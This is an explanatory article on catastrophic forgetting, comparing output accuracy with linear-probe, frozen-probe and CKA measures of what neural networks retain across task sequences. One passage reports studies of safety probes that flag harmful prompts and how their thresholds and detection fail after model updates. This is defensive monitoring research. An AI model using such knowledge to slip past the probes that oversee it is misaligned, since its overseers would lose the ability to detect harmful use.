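# Representation forgetting and performance forgetting when a model is trained on new data

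## What it means to forget in the output and in the representation

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose what they have learned, quickly and drastically, when they learn something new. A network that classifies photographs of animals well, and then trains for a while only on photographs of vehicles, will often do little better than guess on animals. Researchers who examine such networks often find that the activations still distinguish between the animals, and that a simple classifier fitted to those activations recovers much of the lost accuracy. Some of the forgetting is therefore a loss of information, and some is a failure to use information that is still there. The proportions matter to anyone who wants to repair the network with little computation, or who has built a separate tool that uses its activations and hopes to keep using it after the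 next round of training.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small parameter changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old task, so forgetting would be mild. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 then trained simple networks on one set of items after another and found drastic forgetting, even after a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic" because people in a comparable position forget far less. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount this history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* and note that the same network learns both tasks when trained on them in alternation. The network therefore has enough capacity for both, and the forgetting comes from the order of training. Training moves the parameters to lower the error on the current data, and when the old data are absent, nothing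 keeps the parameters near the values that suited them.

Experimenters usually split a dataset into tasks and train the network on one task after another, using only that task's data each time. This series of tasks is called a task sequence. For instance, the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, can be split into ten tasks of ten classes. After each task, the experimenters save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, and they can later run any checkpoint on the test images of any task. Output forgetting is the accuracy of the network's own answers on an old task just after learning it, minus the same accuracy at a later checkpoint.

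That number depends partly on which classes the network has to choose among. In what van de Ven and colleagues call task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the image and picks only among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning, it has to pick among all the classes so far, and it can misclassify an image from an old class simply because the newer classes get larger scores.

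To find where forgetting occurs, researchers treat the network as two parts. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, write it as $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. The backbone $\phi$ turns an input into a vector of activations, the representation. The head $h(z) = Wz + b$ turns that vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Some designs share one head among all tasks, while others give each task its own. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, put a separate linear head for each task on a common backbone. While that network trains on its seventh task, the first task's head stays fixed but the backbone keeps changing, so the head can become mismatched to the representation it receives.

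A linear probe examines the backbone on its own. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that one can insert at any layer. To probe layer $k$, one freezes the network, collects the activations $h_k$ that the layer produces for a set of labelled inputs, and fits a classifier of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$ to predict the labels. Fitting the probe is a convex problem with no poor local optima, so a low score mostly reflects the activations rather than a failure of the fitting.

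A linear probe finds only the information in a representation that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide quickly whether to run. A layer can't hold more information about the input than the layer before it, but probes tend to do better at deeper layers because those layers arrange the remaining information in a more usable form.

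### Three measurements on the same network

Three measurements show what a network retains of an old task after new training. Output accuracy shows whether the network still answers correctly. A refitted probe, which is fitted to the updated network's activations using the old task's labels, tests whether the answer is still linearly decodable from the representation. A probe fitted before the update and applied unchanged tests whether the information is still where it used to be. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call this old probe "frozen" and track both kinds of probe across the public checkpoints of language models.

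Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned the refitted probe into a measure of forgetting, and used it to show that image classifiers can lose much less in the representation than in the output. Let $f_a$ be the backbone at the checkpoint just after the old task and $f_b$ the backbone at a later checkpoint. Let $X_a$ and $Y_a$ be the old task's inputs and labels, and $T$ the accuracy on its test data. Then

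$$\text{representation forgetting} = T(W_a f_a(X_a), Y_a) - T(W_b f_b(X_a), Y_a).$$

Here $W_a$ is the best linear classifier on the old checkpoint's activations for the old task, and $W_b$ is the best linear classifier on the new checkpoint's activations for the same task. The subscript on $W_b$ refers only to the checkpoint. Computing the measure therefore requires old-task inputs and labels at both checkpoints.

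The old probe gives a different quantity, $T(W_a f_b(X_a), Y_a)$: the old classifier on the new activations. Its total drop splits in two by simple arithmetic:

$$T(W_a f_a) - T(W_a f_b) = \underbrace{T(W_a f_a) - T(W_b f_b)}_{\text{representation forgetting}} + \underbrace{T(W_b f_b) - T(W_a f_b)}_{\text{readout misalignment}}.$$

The last term is the accuracy that refitting the classifier recovers. It measures information that is still linearly decodable but no longer where the old classifier needs it. Reporting only representation forgetting omits this term, which can be larger than representation forgetting itself.

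Terms and calculations vary between papers, which makes results harder to compare. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the drop in output accuracy "shallow" forgetting and the drop in probe accuracy "deep" forgetting, and they subtract the earlier accuracy from the later one, so forgetting is negative. Hess and colleagues call the drop in probe accuracy "feature forgetting" and also divide it by what the network gained while training on the task, which can change the conclusion considerably. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) describes representation forgetting as a concept that is not yet well established, with the drop in probe accuracy as one of several measures.

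In a small experiment in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000, while the accuracy of a refitted probe on the last layer fell from 0.616 to 0.468, a representation forgetting of 0.148. The main directions of the first task's activations turned by 79 degrees on average. They did not run an old probe on the final network, so the angle is only a hint that one would have failed.

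The figures should be treated with some caution, as they come from a preprint by two independent researchers that gives the first task's initial accuracy as 0.548 in one table and 0.630 in another. The final accuracy of exactly zero is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the head was choosing among all hundred classes. Before any forgetting, the probe's accuracy was already 0.616, compared with 0.548 for the network's own head, so a little of the later gap between them is not due to forgetting.

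### Four changes to two clouds of points

A toy example makes it easier to see which instrument fails when. Suppose a layer has only two activations, so that each input is a point in the plane. Inputs of class A form a round cloud centred at (2, 0), and inputs of class B an equal cloud centred at (−2, 0). No point lies further than 1 from its centre. A probe reads the first coordinate and answers "A" if it is above 0 and "B" if it is below. The output head happens to use the same rule, and both are always right. Then the network trains on something else, with one of four results:

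Suppose a model represents the old data as two clouds of points in a plane. Training on new data could (a) overwrite the output head and leave the points in place, (b) shift every point by (3, 0), (c) rotate every point by 90 degrees about the origin, or (d) merge the two clouds into one.

After training on new data, one can try to recover the old answer in five ways: by using the current output head, applying the old probe unchanged, applying the old probe with a new threshold, applying an alignment map and then the old probe, or refitting the probe from scratch. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fit an alignment map in *Lost or Hidden?* by running the old task's inputs through both versions of the network and choosing the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise the average of $\|W h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}}\|^2$. This brings the new activations as close as possible, on average,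 to the old activations for the same inputs, and it requires no labels.

| Change | Output head | Old probe | Old probe, threshold moved | Old probe after alignment map | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) head overwritten | fails | works | works (it can stay at 0) | works (the map does nothing) | works |
| (b) shift by (3, 0) | fails | fails | works (threshold 3) | works | works |
| (c) rotation by 90° | fails | fails | fails | works | works |
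| (d) classes merge | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

When only the head changes, the activations stay the same, so anything that worked on them still works. The shift moves the class centres to (5, 0) and (1, 0). Every point now has a positive first coordinate, so the old probe labels every input "A" and is right half the time. The classes are still as far apart as before, and a threshold of 3 on the first coordinate separates them perfectly. The rotation moves the centres to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The first coordinate now has the same distribution in both classes, so no threshold on it can tell them apart. The classes differ in the second coordinate instead, so a refitted probe can separate them, and an alignment map that reverses the rotation makes the old probe right again.

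The merger puts points of both classes in the same places, so no rule based on those positions can tell the classes apart. An alignment map cannot separate them either, because it sends points that coincide to the same spot. Representation forgetting is 0 in the first three cases and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the merger.

The same result holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose the update carries each activation $h$ to $h' = Mh + t$, where the matrix $M$ is invertible. An old rule $w \cdot h > c$ is then equivalent to the rule $w' \cdot h' > c + w' \cdot t$ on the new activations, with $w' = (M^{-1})^{\top} w$. For the shift, $M$ is the identity, so the weights stay the same and only the threshold moves, from 0 to 3. For the rotation, the weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For any such map, some linear probe on the new activations does exactly as well as the old probe did on the old ones, and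 refitting only has to find it. This makes the refitted probe useful for measuring information, but it also means that the probe's accuracy doesn't show where the information lies.

The old probe tolerates some rotation. If the plane turns by an angle $\theta$, the first coordinate of class A's centre becomes $2\cos\theta$. Since the cloud reaches 1 from its centre, the probe makes no mistakes until the rotation passes 60 degrees. At 90 degrees its accuracy is at chance, and at 180 it misclassifies every point. How much movement a probe can tolerate depends on the margin it started with.

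Real updates also mix these cases. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) models a layer as a set of features, each a pattern in the input such as "yellow", encoded along its own direction $\phi_i$. A feature's allocated capacity, $C_i = (\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2 / \sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2$, measures how far it has a direction to itself. With only two features, of equal strength and at an angle $\theta$, each has capacity $1/(1 + \cos^2\theta)$, which falls continuously from 1 when they are at right angles to 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when they coincide, as in the merger. If all the directions turn together, as in the rotation above, every $C_i$ stays the same. If one direction turns towards another, both features lose capacity and become noisier to read, and in this framework later layers cannot undo that loss.

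A refitted probe can fail even when the representation still distinguishes the classes. If class B ended up as a ring around class A, for example, no straight line would separate them, but a curved boundary would. The probe can also succeed when nothing from the old training survives. Alain and Bengio found that passing handwritten digits through a network with random weights reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

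### "The readout is damaged" covers two different situations

People often sum up the gap between output accuracy and probe accuracy by saying that the information survives but the readout is damaged. In the toy example, this is true of the overwritten head, the shift and the rotation, and all three have the same output accuracy and representation forgetting. But an old probe works exactly as before after the head is overwritten, while after the shift or the rotation it is useless until someone repairs it.

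Davari and colleagues offer a thought experiment similar to the rotation. Permuting the activations that feed the task heads would make every head fail, although the network would have lost no knowledge about the data. An old probe on those activations would fail too. When each task has its own head, and that head is left unchanged after its task, output accuracy can fall only because the activations no longer match the head or because information has been lost. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* and define readout misalignment as the difference in accuracy between a task's original readout and one newly trained on the current activations. The original readout is in effect an old probe. With a single shared head, new training can change both the head and the activations, and output accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

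Something close to a pure shift happens in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts to a language model. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated release without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 combinations of update and dataset, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes' ranking of prompts barely changed. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any combination. Shifting all scores equally would likewise preserve their order while moving some across the threshold, but Shire and Kim needed a change in the scores' spread as well as a shift to explain their results. Resetting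 the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine combinations of their first phase.

The output head fails in every row of the toy table, so the table leaves out another case that matters for updates of this sort. A network trained end to end can rotate its representation and adjust its head to match. It then answers as well as before, and a refitted probe does well, but the old probe fails. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) warn that if a monitor is trained once and kept fixed, the updated model may still encode the distinction while the old probe no longer detects it reliably.

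### The readout of a middle layer

In an image classifier probed just before its output, the readout, or head, is one matrix. A language model usually has no task-specific head. It passes activations through dozens of layers, then converts the final layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. If someone probes layer 15 of a 32-layer model, layers 16 to 32 and the final map to tokens together correspond to the head.

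In a language model, an update that changes only layers 16 to 32 is thus analogous to overwriting the head. It leaves the activations at layer 15 unchanged for any given prompt, so an old probe there scores the same however much the model's behaviour has changed. If the update also changes earlier layers, the activations at layer 15 can change, and the later layers may or may not adapt. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, so any mixture of these effects is possible. The mixture can also vary with depth, because a change in an early layer affects every layer after it. Masip and colleagues conjecture that such changes compound through the later layers.

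If a layer's activations, taken together, lose some information, later layers cannot recover it. But a probe on a language model often uses the activations at a single token, commonly the last, and later layers can still get information from the other tokens through attention. The representations of two classes can therefore merge at the probed token while the model still answers correctly.

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the layers between the representation and the output may still have preserved the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the final representation be $Z$ itself, and let the model's output scores be 0 for class 0 and $Z - 2$ for class 1. The score for class 1 is then −2 or −1, so the model always answers class 0, while a probe on the representation is right on every one of the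 model's errors. The output scores still determine $Z$ completely, and adding 1.5 to the score for class 1 would make every answer right. As with the shift, the errors come from a fixed cut-off in the wrong place.

One attempt to test for the difference used Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, in a task where the model has to recall which item a prompt paired with a given name. The researchers fitted one decoder to the model's final activations and another to its scores for the candidate answers, then compared the two on 193 trials that the fully trained model had got wrong. The decoder fitted to the activations did not do detectably better. This is weak evidence either way, because each decoder had about 20 training examples per class, and the better one was right on 18% of those trials, compared with the 17% expected from picking at random among the six items in the prompt.

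## Image-classification sequences tested with refitted probes

Most early research on catastrophic forgetting tried to prevent it, and few researchers had examined which layers of a network changed. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied this in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, using short sequences of image tasks. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes. They trained three common image architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one task after the other, with a separate head for each task. They also built a sequence from CIFAR-100 in which the labels stay the same but the images change. For example, "aquatic mammals" covers dolphins at first and whales later.

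To compare a layer before and after the second task, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. One runs the same images through both versions of the network and collects the layer's activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and every column centred on zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

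where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the new activations are the old ones shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled. Layers near the input kept scores close to 1 after the second task, while layers near the output changed a great deal.

Interventions on the layers supported the same conclusion. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task about as well as it did without freezing. After the second task, they also reset blocks of layers to their parameters from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the lowest.

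These results show where the change that spoils the output occurs, but they don't show that it destroyed information. Restoring the top layers would repair the old head's input whether the second task had erased the distinctions between the old classes or only rotated them. In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues ran the first task's images through the network after it had forgotten that task and fitted a linear classifier to activations from all its stages. Such a classifier might do well merely because a network has many more activations than an image has pixels, which spreads the images over many dimensions. As a control, they fitted the same classifier to the activations of a network with random weights.

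| Network | Accuracy before second task | Accuracy after second task | Linear classifier on activations after second task | Same classifier, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

For ResNet and VGG, the classifier came within about a point of the network's original accuracy, and for DenseNet it recovered most of a 39-point loss. It gave more weight to earlier layers than a classifier fitted before the second task, which relied mostly on the final ones. The near-complete recovery is therefore compatible with real losses in the last layer, the only one the head uses.

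### Longer sequences and methods that resist forgetting

Davari and colleagues used refitted probes as their main measure and applied them to much longer sequences. One sequence began with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and continued with indoor scenes (5,360 images in 67 classes), bird species (6,033 images in 200 classes, from the CUB dataset) and flowers (2,040 images in 102 classes). The others each split a single dataset: CIFAR-100 into 10 tasks, MiniImageNet into 20, and a 32-by-32-pixel version of ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes. All were task-incremental, with a separate head for each task.

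The experiments compared plain fine-tuning with three methods designed to reduce forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records the old network's outputs on the new images and penalises the network for departing from them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, with a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. Experience replay stores some old images, here 5 or 20 per class, and mixes them into later training.

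The clearest figures for ImageNet come from a VGG-16 network that scored 71.6% on it before any further training. After the network had learned the bird species, the results were:

| Training on birds | ImageNet, network's own output | ImageNet, refitted probe | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| EWC, $\lambda$ = 500 | 50.8% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| EWC, $\lambda$ = 8,000 | 60.3% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
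| LwF | 63.6% | 67.2% | 75.7% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered output accuracy by 21 points, but a refitted probe came within about 7 points of the original network. LwF beat plain fine-tuning by 13 points at the output but by less than 3 on the probe, so most of its apparent advantage came from keeping the representation matched to the old head. When Davari and colleagues trained on scenes first and then birds, the probe scored higher on the plainly fine-tuned network than on the LwF network.

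Output forgetting also depends on training details. Li and Hoiem, who devised LwF, measured 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet after plain fine-tuning on scenes, whereas Davari and colleagues got 53.6%. Davari and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation and to skipping a warm-up that trains only the new head. The warm-up explanation is plausible, because Ramasesh and colleagues found that training the new head alone for up to five passes through the data reduced forgetting in all three of their network designs, with almost no loss of performance on the new task.

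### Why strong EWC learns the new task badly

EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that parameter. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value.

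A one-parameter example shows how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. If the new task's loss is a parabola with curvature $H$, the combined loss is lowest at a fraction $H/(H + \lambda F)$ of the way from the old value to the value that minimizes the new task's loss. If the parameter moves halfway when $\lambda = 500$, then $500F = H$, and it moves only 1/17 of the way (about 6%) when $\lambda = 8{,}000$. The old head then receives activations close to those it was trained on, but only because the network has hardly adapted to the new task.

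Davari and colleagues found this trade-off in a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on images cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. Of all the methods that stored no old images, EWC with $\lambda = 8{,}000$ best preserved accuracy on ImageNet, whether measured at the network's output or with a probe. But on the new tasks it reached only 42.1% on scenes, 38.3% on birds and 79.1% on flowers, where plain fine-tuning reached 56.9%, 54.5% and 89.3%. In the larger VGG-16, EWC was only about 2 points less accurate per new task. Comparing methods only on old tasks, by either measure, will favour a network that has learned little since.

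### The loss function, width and depth

Davari and colleagues also varied what the network tries to do on each task. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards the network for giving the correct class a high score, and it trains the head along with the backbone. Supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) uses no head. If $z_i$ is the network's output for image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, the loss for that image is

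$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The loss falls as images of the same class move closer together relative to the rest of the batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in closeness. SimCLR is a similar loss that uses no labels and instead pulls each image towards a randomly altered copy of itself.

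The next table lists accuracy on the first task of the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence after training on all ten. The networks with heads had scored between 82% and 84% on it immediately after the first task. The standard network is a ResNet-18, the wide one has four times as many channels, and the deep one has 101 layers.

| Training | Output, standard | Probe, standard | Probe, wide | Probe, deep |
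|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.8% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| SupCon | no head | 70.4% | 74.3% | 71.9% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Replay, 5 per class | 52.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| Replay, 20 per class | 61.3% | 76.0% | 78.8% | 77.1% |

The methods differ by 40 points in output accuracy and by 11 in probe accuracy. Storing 20 images per class instead of 5 raised output accuracy by 9 points and probe accuracy by 2, so the smaller buffer preserved most of the linearly decodable information that the larger one did. SupCon, which stores no images, matched LwF.

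The loss function also affected how probe accuracy changed during training. With cross-entropy, probe accuracy on the first task fell over several tasks. With SimCLR it started lower, dropped once and then stayed nearly flat, and with SupCon it dropped and then slowly rose. In the 200-task sequence, plain fine-tuning with cross-entropy eventually matched LwF's probe accuracy, and SupCon surpassed replay with five images per class. Davari and colleagues report these patterns but do not test why the contrastive losses behave differently.

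A bigger network did not help plain fine-tuning when measured by output accuracy. At the end of the sequence, the standard network scored 20.8% on the first task, the wide one 21.2% and the deep one 19.8%. Ramasesh and colleagues had likewise found that the share of output accuracy a network lost hardly depended on its width. Probe accuracy on the first task, however, was 5.7 points higher for the wide network and 3.1 points higher for the deep one than for the standard one. The three networks had started within about a point of each other on that task, so a better start can't explain much of the gain. The gain could still reflect better general features as well as better retention of the first task, because the probe's average accuracy over all ten tasks also rose with network size.

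### Why CKA is a poor measure of forgetting

A low CKA score shows that the activations have changed, but not whether the change did any harm. Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment and fitted a probe to each block of the ResNet before and after the second task. Its own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. They set the probe results beside the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues:

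| ResNet block | Probe after first task | Probe after second task | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

CKA and probe accuracy both show most of the change near the output. But CKA falls from 0.78 in block 3 to 0.31 in block 4, while the loss in probe accuracy is the same in both blocks. A block of the VGG network with a CKA of 0.66 lost 6.1 points of probe accuracy, more than any block of the ResNet. In the ResNet's block 1, probe accuracy improved after the second task, which CKA cannot show because it only measures similarity.

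The example of two clouds shows why CKA and probe accuracy can disagree. Suppose that points fill the clouds around (2, 0) and (−2, 0) evenly, and that new training stretches the second coordinate tenfold. The first coordinate, which separates the classes, stays the same, so even the old probe makes no mistakes. CKA still falls to 0.23 because directions with large variance dominate the score. CKA can also stay high when the information that separates the classes is lost. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction and the classes differ only along another that holds 1/26 of the total, erasing the second direction leaves CKA above 0.99.

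### Other ways to test the same representation

Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, judge a representation on tasks held out of the training sequence, rather than with a refitted probe on old tasks. They fine-tune copies of the network on small labelled samples from the held-out tasks (between 50 and 1,600 images) and average the resulting accuracies. They argue that testing on old tasks mixes up the quality of a representation with how much the network has forgotten.

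Zhang and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, into 20 tasks. Plain training scored 58.6% on the held-out tasks and 39.9% on the tasks it had trained on. Replay with 2,000 stored images raised accuracy on the old tasks to 60.1%, but on the held-out tasks only to 59.7%. A version of EWC lowered old-task accuracy to 33.5% and left held-out accuracy at 58.6%. The representation of a plainly trained network kept improving over the tasks, although it fell further behind that of a network trained on all of them together. They conclude that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are largely separate. Their test suits someone who wants a good starting point for new tasks, but it can't show how much of an old task survives, because a network could lose everything specific to the old classes and still learn new ones well.

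They did find damage to features in an artificial setting, where they knew which features the network ought to learn. They trained a four-layer network on 50 regression tasks. The answers on odd-numbered tasks depended on one pair of linear features of the input, and those on even-numbered tasks depended on another pair. They then measured how closely units in the first layer matched the true features for the odd-numbered tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match improved whenever the network trained on an odd-numbered task, worsened on each even-numbered one, and levelled off at around 0.8. Adding gates that let the network switch off unneeded units, which shielded them from training, brought the match close to 1. Features can therefore degrade while a task doesn't use them, though the damage here was partial and the network repaired it when the features became useful again.

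The choice of probe affects which training method looks best. In *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining*, Sun, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then gave each probe a tenth of the labelled data. They compared a nearest-neighbour probe, which assigns each image the label of the stored examples with the most similar activations, with a linear probe and with fine-tuning the whole network on the old task. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two datasets, with ranks in brackets.

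| Training method | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.6% (5) | 88.3% (4) | 93.5% (2) |
| New head first, then everything | 84.0% (3) | 90.2% (3) | 93.7% (1) |
| Synaptic intelligence | 85.9% (1) | 90.9% (1) | 91.1% (4) |
| Dark experience replay | 84.8% (2) | 90.7% (2) | 93.3% (3) |
| Unsupervised continual learning | 82.5% (4) | 88.2% (5) | 87.1% (5) |

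Synaptic intelligence, which like EWC penalises parameter changes, leads plain training by 8 points under nearest neighbours and by under 3 with a linear probe, but trails it by more than 2 after fine-tuning. The toy stretch may explain why the lead is larger under nearest neighbours. Stretching an irrelevant coordinate distorts the distances between points, so with few stored examples a point's nearest neighbour may belong to the wrong class, while a linear probe can ignore that coordinate. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so it tests how well the network relearns a task. Sun and colleagues argue that this is still the test that matters to practitioners, who will use whichever method of adaptation works best.

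### Resetting the classifier

In June 2026, Trivedi and Melwani used a classifier reset to argue that catastrophic forgetting is mainly a failure of access. They took a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task had fallen to zero, froze its backbone, and trained a new head on that task's images. The new head reached an accuracy of 0.415, about three quarters of the original 0.548. They describe the reset as a stronger test than probing.

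In this network, however, a new linear head on a frozen backbone is a linear probe on the last layer. Trivedi and Melwani's probe on the same activations had reached 0.468, so the two results must differ because of how they fitted the classifiers, and resetting the head adds no independent evidence. The finding also isn't new, as Zhang and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Xiong, Ren and Urtasun with showing that retraining the final layer largely recovers accuracy on past tasks. Trivedi and Melwani also cite as evidence the fact that saved checkpoints still score as well as they did when saved, but this would be true however much the final network had forgotten.

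Trivedi and Melwani's layer-by-layer probes show that the first three of the network's four stages kept 100% to 104% of their accuracy on the first task. The last stage, which feeds the head, kept 76%, which amounts to losing almost 30% of its accuracy above chance. But before any forgetting, a probe on the first stage had reached an accuracy of 0.645 and a probe on the last only 0.616. In the ResNet that Davari and colleagues probed, accuracy climbed from 64% in the first block to 86% in the last. The deeper layers of Trivedi and Melwani's network had added little that a linear classifier could use, and its early layers probably held general visual features that training on other photographs would maintain.

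In a follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) repeated the reset after each of the ten tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.770 to 0.094, while accuracy with the reset averaged 0.696 over the ten checkpoints, one of which predates any forgetting. The architecture and dataset were the same as before, but the starting accuracy was far above the earlier 0.548. This time the reset did better than the probe, which averaged 0.659. Averaged over all ten tasks, the first stage retained 100% of its probe accuracy and the last stage 88%.

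The paper's main claim is that the recoverable information stays within about 8 of 512 dimensions, however many tasks follow. It measures this by finding the lowest rank the probe's weight matrix can be reduced to while keeping 90% of the probe's accuracy. A ten-class probe's weight matrix has only ten rows, so its rank can't exceed 10, and the steady values between 7 and 9 give little information about the network. Trivedi and Melwani acknowledge that one architecture and one dataset can't establish a general law. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between training runs.

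These experiments support the view that a new readout can recover much of the lost output accuracy, but not the stronger claim that nothing is erased. Filus and colleagues found that an alignment map restored most of the old probe's accuracy, but recovery was incomplete for every training method except LwF.

### Old labels and features that are not specific to the old task

A refitted probe needs labelled examples of the old task, and its accuracy depends heavily on how many it has. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence, a linear probe fitted to the first task's training set reached 70.4% accuracy on that task using Davari and colleagues' SupCon network. They also tested a classifier that needs only five labelled images per class. It averages each class's activations and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average, and it reached 48.0% on the same representation. A user with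 no old labels could not reach either figure, even though the representation contains the same information.

A refitted probe also cannot show whether the network kept a feature from the old task or acquired it later. Edges, colours and textures that a network learns from photographs of vehicles may also help it classify animals. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a ResNet on one task, then on another, and then on the first again. It did better on the first task than a network trained on that task for all three periods, evidently because it had learned something useful from the second task.

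Davari and colleagues got a more striking result in an online setting, where the network sees each image only once. Immediately after the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the standard network trained with cross-entropy scored 18.6% on it. After all ten, a refitted probe scored 39.8% on it. The probe trained for 20 passes over the data, which may account for part of the difference. But the network had barely learned the first task, so it had little to retain, and much of the later accuracy probably came from training on the next nine tasks.

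This is why Hess and colleagues compare the loss in probe accuracy with what the network had gained from learning the task. The random network in Ramasesh and colleagues' appendix is too weak a control for this purpose because it has learned the features of neither task. A stricter control would be a network trained only on the second task.

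## How much of the recovered accuracy came from the old task

Researchers have often read high probe scores as evidence that representations forget little. Davari and colleagues concluded that representations often forget only minimally under plain fine-tuning, "without losing critical task information". Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of catastrophic forgetting in representations.

Hess and colleagues object that a high score may come from general features that the network had before the old task or acquired after it. Finding out what the network retained from a task requires first knowing how much the network learned from it.

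### Counting only what the task added

Let $r_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ once the network has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. This can be either the network's own accuracy or that of a refitted probe. Hess and colleagues define the relative forgetting of task $j$ after $n$ further tasks as

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{j,j} - r_{j+n,j}}{r_{j,j} - r_{j-1,j}}.$$

The numerator is the drop in accuracy that most papers report, and the denominator is the accuracy gained while training on the task. A value of 0 means the network has kept the whole gain, and 1 means its accuracy is back where it was before training on the task. The value exceeds 1 if later training pushes accuracy below that starting point, and is negative if later training lifts accuracy above the peak.

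Here is an example with invented numbers, for a task with five classes:

| | Before the task | Just after it | Later | Gain | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | 20% | 80% | 25% | 60 points | 55 points | 92% |
| Probe accuracy | 60% | 78% | 62% | 18 points | 16 points | 89% |

Training on the old task had added only 18 points to the probe's accuracy, and 16 of them were lost. The representation still looks more than three times as robust as the output if forgetting is measured by the absolute drop in accuracy.

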